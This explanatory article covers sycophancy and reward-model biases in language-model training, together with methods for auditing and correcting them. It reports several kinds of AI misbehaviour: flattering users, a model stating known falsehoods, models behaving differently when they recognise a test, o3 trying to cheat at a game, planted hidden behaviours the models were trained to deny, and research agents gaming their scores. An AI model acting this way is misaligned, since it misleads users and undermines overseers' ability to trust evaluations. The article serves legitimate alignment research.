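Flattery is more harmful when the user is wrong. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often a user's suggestion changed the scores of five reward models on multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the models switched from favoring the right answer to favoring a wrong one that the user suggested.

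| Reward model | School math | MMLU (exam questions) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% | 55.3% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% | 34.6% | 33.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 30.5% |

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such scores predict what happens when developers select for high reward. They took factual questions and added either a user's tentative wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones.

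They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the error more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase flattery on one question and reduce it on another. The change should be small when the language model almost never agrees with the error, because there are few agreeing answers to select.

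### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the main models in ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been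 limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how this could happen without any single reward changing. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of $w$ and the primary signal a weight of $1-w$, flattery changes the total reward by

$$-0.3(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8w - 0.3$$

Flattery loses reward when $w$ is below 0.375 and gains reward when it is above. A small increase in the weight of user feedback could therefore switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it.

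OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

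The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. If users rated flattering answers higher, flattery would raise the trial results as well as the reward. The expert testers used a different standard, which may be why they noticed something wrong.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about a day.

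OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward. User memory could also have contributed, since OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though not in general.

### Flattery in 2026 models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Replies that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing became slightly more common. A model that criticizes everything would do well on a test of flattery alone, so it helps to measure excessive negativity too.

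Progress on related kinds of honesty has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed a developer's instructions to make claims it knew were false, if it judged them fairly harmless. Like flattery of a user, this is going along with someone at the expense of the truth. Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between answers, so its training may still reward agreement.

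Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit conversations, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had found only modest effects. A low flattery score in an audit is still good news, but the rate in ordinary conversations could be higher.

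### Errors of credit or faithful learning

A reward model that favors padding raters would reject has credited the wrong feature, but one that favors flattery because raters prefer it has learned their preferences correctly. Shapira and colleagues explain sycophancy in the second way. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average reward favors agreement exactly when raters' choices, converted to log-odds, lean toward it. Their argument assumes unlimited ratings, and this result also assumes that the reward model can fit the ratings exactly, which together exclude most errors of the first kind.

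Ratings alone can't settle the question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different reward functions can fit the same choices, no matter how many choices there are. If the better answer were longer in every rated pair, no amount of such data would show whether raters wanted quality or length. Changing one feature and asking people to choose again provides the missing information, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment is useful here.

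Their results suggest that the reward models accurately learned people's taste for lists but rewarded length by mistake. People usually rejected the longer version when little else changed. The models probably made the same mistake with vagueness, although the researchers were the only human judges of it. Raters had slightly favored answers with jargon in the original pairs but mostly rejected them in the rewritten ones, so the models may have rewarded jargon because expertise tends to accompany it.

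There is good evidence that people reward flattery. In March 2026, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, one conversation with a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more interested in using it again. A reward based on their satisfaction would encourage flattery even if the reward model made no mistakes.

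Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is more likely to share the prompt's misconception. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

Raters' tastes don't explain all the flattery, however. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B switched to the user's wrong answer more often than the much larger Skywork-Qwen-8B on all four sets of questions, and more than twice as often in math. If the two learned from the same ratings, as seems likely, the ratings can't explain the difference. The smaller model may be worse at recognizing correct answers and so rely more on the user's suggestion, much as a reward model that can't detect quality relies on length.

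AI raters with written rules don't reliably solve the problem either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a separate weight to each behavior on a list. It learned from the choices of Gemma, a Google model that followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Gemma may have favored flattery despite the rule, or flattery may have accompanied something else it favored, such as warmth.

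When features overlap like this, correcting one can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalty made its answers shorter, as intended, but also made them overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

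## Finding and preventing unintended habits

Lamparth and colleagues measured a model's confidence as well as the length of its answers, so they could see that their length penalty had made it overconfident. Chang and Smith likewise had to score videos to discover that rats that had mostly stopped biting a lever were sniffing it instead. Animal researchers have several controls to find out what keeps a behavior going, and each has a version that could work in model training.

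### Laboratory controls in model training

To run a yoked control like the one with rats, a developer would train two copies of a language model on the same prompts. The first copy would earn rewards for its answers, and the second would receive the same number of rewards for each prompt, assigned at random. If three of the first copy's eight answers to a prompt earned a reward, three of the second copy's eight answers would receive one at random. A habit that became equally common in both copies would have to come from chance, the training method or the starting model. If a habit became more common only in the first copy, run after run, it probably raised that copy's reward.

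A simpler version shuffles a model's rewards among its own answers to each prompt, but the match is less exact. A group of answers that are all correct gives GRPO no training signal. A normally trained model gradually produces more of these groups, while a model with shuffled rewards may not, so the two would soon be getting different amounts of training.

The random-reward experiments on Qwen and OLMo come closest to this control, but coin-toss rewards do not match the reward rate of a normally trained model. Results also varied so much between runs that a developer would need several partner models, each costing about as much to train as the lead model.

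In omission training, the behavior cancels the reward, as pecking did for Williams and Williams's pigeons. Shao and colleagues ran a similar test by withholding the format reward from answers containing Python, and the gain in accuracy disappeared. The length penalty is a milder version because a long answer loses only part of its reward. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens.

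As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the drop. Stated confidence probably rose because hedges were the easiest words to drop: they take up space, and reward models already give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

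Removing a behavior to test its effect is easier with models than with animals. A developer can delete a phrase from a stored answer and score the answer again, whereas an experimenter can't remove a turn that a pigeon has already made. Removing all of a model's reasoning gives less clear results, as the forced-answer test on the loan model showed.

Agents' actions are harder to remove, since everything that follows depends on them. In a report from a research training program, Gerson and Aditya instead restarted the agent 20 times from just before an action and 20 times from just after it, then compared how often it cheated. The agents were playing tic-tac-toe on a large board against a strong opponent. OpenAI's o3 sometimes tried to read the opponent's code. It got only an error message, but it was more likely to cheat after trying. GPT-5 did not show this effect. The test covered only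 four of o3's games, and with 20 continuations from each point, even a difference of 30 percentage points could be due to chance.

The remaining control is a record of everything the learner does, like the one Staddon and Simmelhag made of their pigeons' 16 activities. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with a large Qwen3 model learning Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. They ran the game records through another model, Gemma 3, and used a network called a sparse autoencoder to break down Gemma's internal activity into many separate features, often recognizable as concepts. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training.

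The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during part of the game. Late in training, the model was sending more duplicate messages and also writing more duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues think the message habit carried over to the diary. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a comparison run without the message bonus. Training cost about $30,000, and the researchers had only one successful run and one unsuccessful run to compare. In the successful run, the model began using the end-turn command more often at step 6, three steps before its rewards rose above those of the other run.

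### An audit with numbers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 rollouts, 200 of which begin with "Clearly". If 120 of those 200 earned the reward, and so did 480 of the other 800, the reward rate is 60% with or without the word, and the contingency is zero. If 144 of the 200 earned it instead, the rate with the word is 72% and the contingency is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, so the reward seems to reinforce the habit.

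Treating the rollouts as independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{800}} \approx 0.036$$

The difference is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The zero in the other case has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in each direction, so the reward could still favor the word by 5 points. The developer would need about 4,700 rollouts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

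Pooling different prompts can also create a false difference of 12 points, much as pooling stories and tax advice did for goblins. In the table, the model uses "Clearly" more often on easy prompts than on hard ones.

| | Rewarded with "Clearly" | Rewarded without "Clearly" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 128 of 160 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Hard prompts | 16 of 40 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All prompts | 144 of 200 (72%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |

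The word makes no difference on either kind of prompt. The audit shows a false difference, but GRPO would not systematically strengthen the word, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

The same mistake can hide a real effect. Suppose the word raises the reward rate from 80% to 92% on easy prompts and from 40% to 52% on hard ones, but 160 of its 200 uses are on hard prompts. The overall rate with the word is then 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 52% = 60%, the same as without it.

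Sorting prompts into easy and hard solves only part of the problem, since prompts differ in many other ways. It is safer to find the difference within each prompt and then average the differences. A suitable weight for each prompt is

$$w = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1 + n_0}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of answers with the word and $n_0$ the number without it. With eight answers to a prompt, an even split has a weight of 2, and a single "Clearly" has a weight of about 0.9. If all eight answers contain the word, the weight is zero. Training records therefore can't reveal what a habit does for the reward once it has spread to every answer.

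Even among answers to the same prompt, "Clearly" may appear more often in better answers, as goblins may have done, so the developer should also delete the word from the 200 answers and score them again. If the reward rate falls from 72% to 60%, the grader was rewarding the word, but if it stays at 72%, the grader was rewarding something else in those answers.

### Searching for habits nobody suspected

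The audit works only if somebody already suspects the word. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 search for candidates automatically in the ratings, the reward model or the trained model's behavior.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search human ratings of paired answers for features that influence raters. They turn the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model puts each feature into words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length.

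In ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and answers with headings, lists and bold text were 19 points more likely to win. Raters in another dataset, HH-RLHF, favored refusing violent or illegal requests, so a developer who combines the two datasets may be training on contradictory ratings. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 such features as helpful. In a third dataset, 60.4% of the explanations that some raters gave for their choices matched at least one feature active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. These features are only correlated with raters' choices, so they are candidates for a removal test.

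*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that includes the removal test. A language model looks at scored answers and suggests features that might have raised their scores. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps features that raise the reward model's score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges to make answers worse, and then tries variations on them.

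A search across 20 topics for biases in a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, left 17 candidates after screening, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. On political questions, for example, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. In a related test, adding details about events that never happened also raised the score. Some biases were specific to a topic. Putting an answer in list form raised its score by 2.30 points on how-to questions but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts.

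The 10 confirmed biases depend on Claude's judgment of what is undesirable. One favored suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was distressing the user, which many people would consider good advice. Wang and colleagues also planted biases to see what the first stage of the search would miss. That stage did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share didn't. Like the audit, it has trouble detecting a habit that appears in nearly every answer.

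Other methods suggest that a search may need little data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspicious patterns, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 pairs of answers. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark and recovered known biases involving length, formatting and apologetic refusals, which had not been specified in advance.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write a grading guide that would lead an AI judge to make the same choices as a reward model. The best guides for a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices reached about 76% agreement. According to one guide, concrete content was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and so was a confident tone that confirmed the user's view. The remaining 24% could reflect many habits that the guide doesn't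 mention.

Yan and colleagues tested whether a description of an agent's habit helped a language model tell which excerpt in a pair came from early in training and which from late. Descriptions based on groups of related features helped in 26 of 29 cases (90%), those based on single features in 9 of 20 (45%), and those that a language model had written from summaries of the games in 3 of 14 (21%). But the researchers chose one excerpt in each pair because it showed the habit, so the test measured how easy the habit was to recognize more than how much it had changed.

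The descriptions helped people less. People's accuracy rose for 7 of 12 grouped features and 1 of 6 summary-based descriptions, and fell with some descriptions. Experts on the game had earlier rated the summary-based descriptions as the most helpful kind, so a description that convinces experts doesn't necessarily help people in practice.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) tested a detector for agents that copy an answer from a source instead of working it out. On 50 hand-labeled records, the detector caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions. So 94% of its flags were correct, but copying was unusually common in this sample. If only 5% of records involved copying and the error rates stayed the same, about 19% of flags would be correct. That estimate is rough because the test included only 12 honest solutions.

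Detection rates are easier to measure when researchers plant the habits themselves, because they know what there is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. An investigator agent could question a model and then make ten guesses. It found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text.

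Tools that worked well on their own didn't always help the agent, which sometimes ignored them or misread the results. Trying to make the model more honest by changing its internal activity reduced success to 22.3%. The best tool worked much better on models trained on documents describing the behavior than on models trained on example conversations. None of these models learned the behavior through reinforcement learning, so the rates may not apply to habits learned from rewards.

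*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. This result applies to strong habits, because the researchers screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

### Correcting the ratings and the reward

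Once developers have found a habit, they can correct the ratings that favored it. Movva and colleagues relabeled LMArena examples in which users had voted against refusals, often in favor of harmful answers. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, without reducing overall performance. Such corrections can go too far. The developers of several recent reward models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, but *One Bias After Another* found that some of these models now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

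The paper also describes a way to fix a finished reward model. The researchers average the model's internal activity over long answers and over short ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1, that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activity $\mathbf{h}$ for each new answer before the model scores it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

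In an older reward model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced an unfair penalty on answers that express uncertainty. It did not solve sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to favor both correct and wrong suggestions from users.

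Most corrections of this kind need someone to identify the bias first. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, targets five style biases chosen in advance, including length and the number of paragraphs. *RewardExplainer* instead used the patterns it had discovered to retrain three reward models. All three did better on two tests of bias and kept most of their general ability.

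A better score on a test of bias doesn't guarantee better answers. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction that, with all prompts pooled, had reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the original one. Pooling the prompts hid this bias, which is the same error as in the audit with easy and hard prompts.

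They also retested the method from *One Bias After Another*, which some of them had helped develop. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers, the picks improved for four of the five models but got worse for the fifth.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction to a reward from one that moves the problem elsewhere. The trained model will write different answers from those in the test, and a feature that is rare in the test may become common. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the problem had moved. They recommend using at least two different starting models, training each on the corrected reward or at least using the reward to select its answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

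### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes developers can't remove a bad training example without losing something useful that it teaches. With inoculation prompting, they keep the example but add an instruction that asks for the bad trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They omit the instruction when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to show the trait only when asked.

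Two papers from October 2025 share the method's name. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) gives a simple mathematical explanation. It assumes that training pushes a trait toward the level the reward favors, regardless of the prompt. If the reward favors flattery in 80% of answers and the model flatters in 20%, training adds 60 percentage points. If an instruction to flatter has already raised the rate to 75%, training adds only 5 points, so less change carries over to ordinary prompts. Consistent with this, prompts that brought out more of the bad trait before training left less of it afterward.

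However, inoculated models can still show the trait. The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), studied models trained on insecure computer code. Such training can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. The inoculated models rarely behaved this way by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought out the behavior. Instructions that only mentioned writing code, including "You write secure code", also brought it out to some degree, so a user could trigger it by accident.

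The method also needs a prompt that brings out the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to do this, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten versions of one prompt and kept the most effective, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". With a weak prompt, most of the habit may still spread. OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, for instance, called for playfulness but not for goblins, and the model mentioned goblins in ordinary answers too.

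### AI agents that search for remedies

Comparing remedies takes a lot of researchers' time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the model's scores on three to five tests.

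The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. A method that scored 40% on two tests and 0% on a third would get zero, though its ordinary average would be 27%. This made it hard to succeed by improving the result on one test at the expense of another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

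For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests mattered because improvements from optimizing a single test did not generalize. The maze agents that relied too heavily on their usual routes likewise needed more varied experience.

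The agents reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. In two sycophancy runs that served as baselines for other experiments, the best methods achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods received noisy scores, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, since an agent's use of Claude costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

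Chen and colleagues found that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) and excluded those methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan.

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so in a further experiment Chen and colleagues had an agent work on all ten failures at once and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 examples, that model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The researchers did not test whether such improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also had a test for every failure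 from the start, whereas a habit like ChatGPT's goblins has no test until someone notices it.
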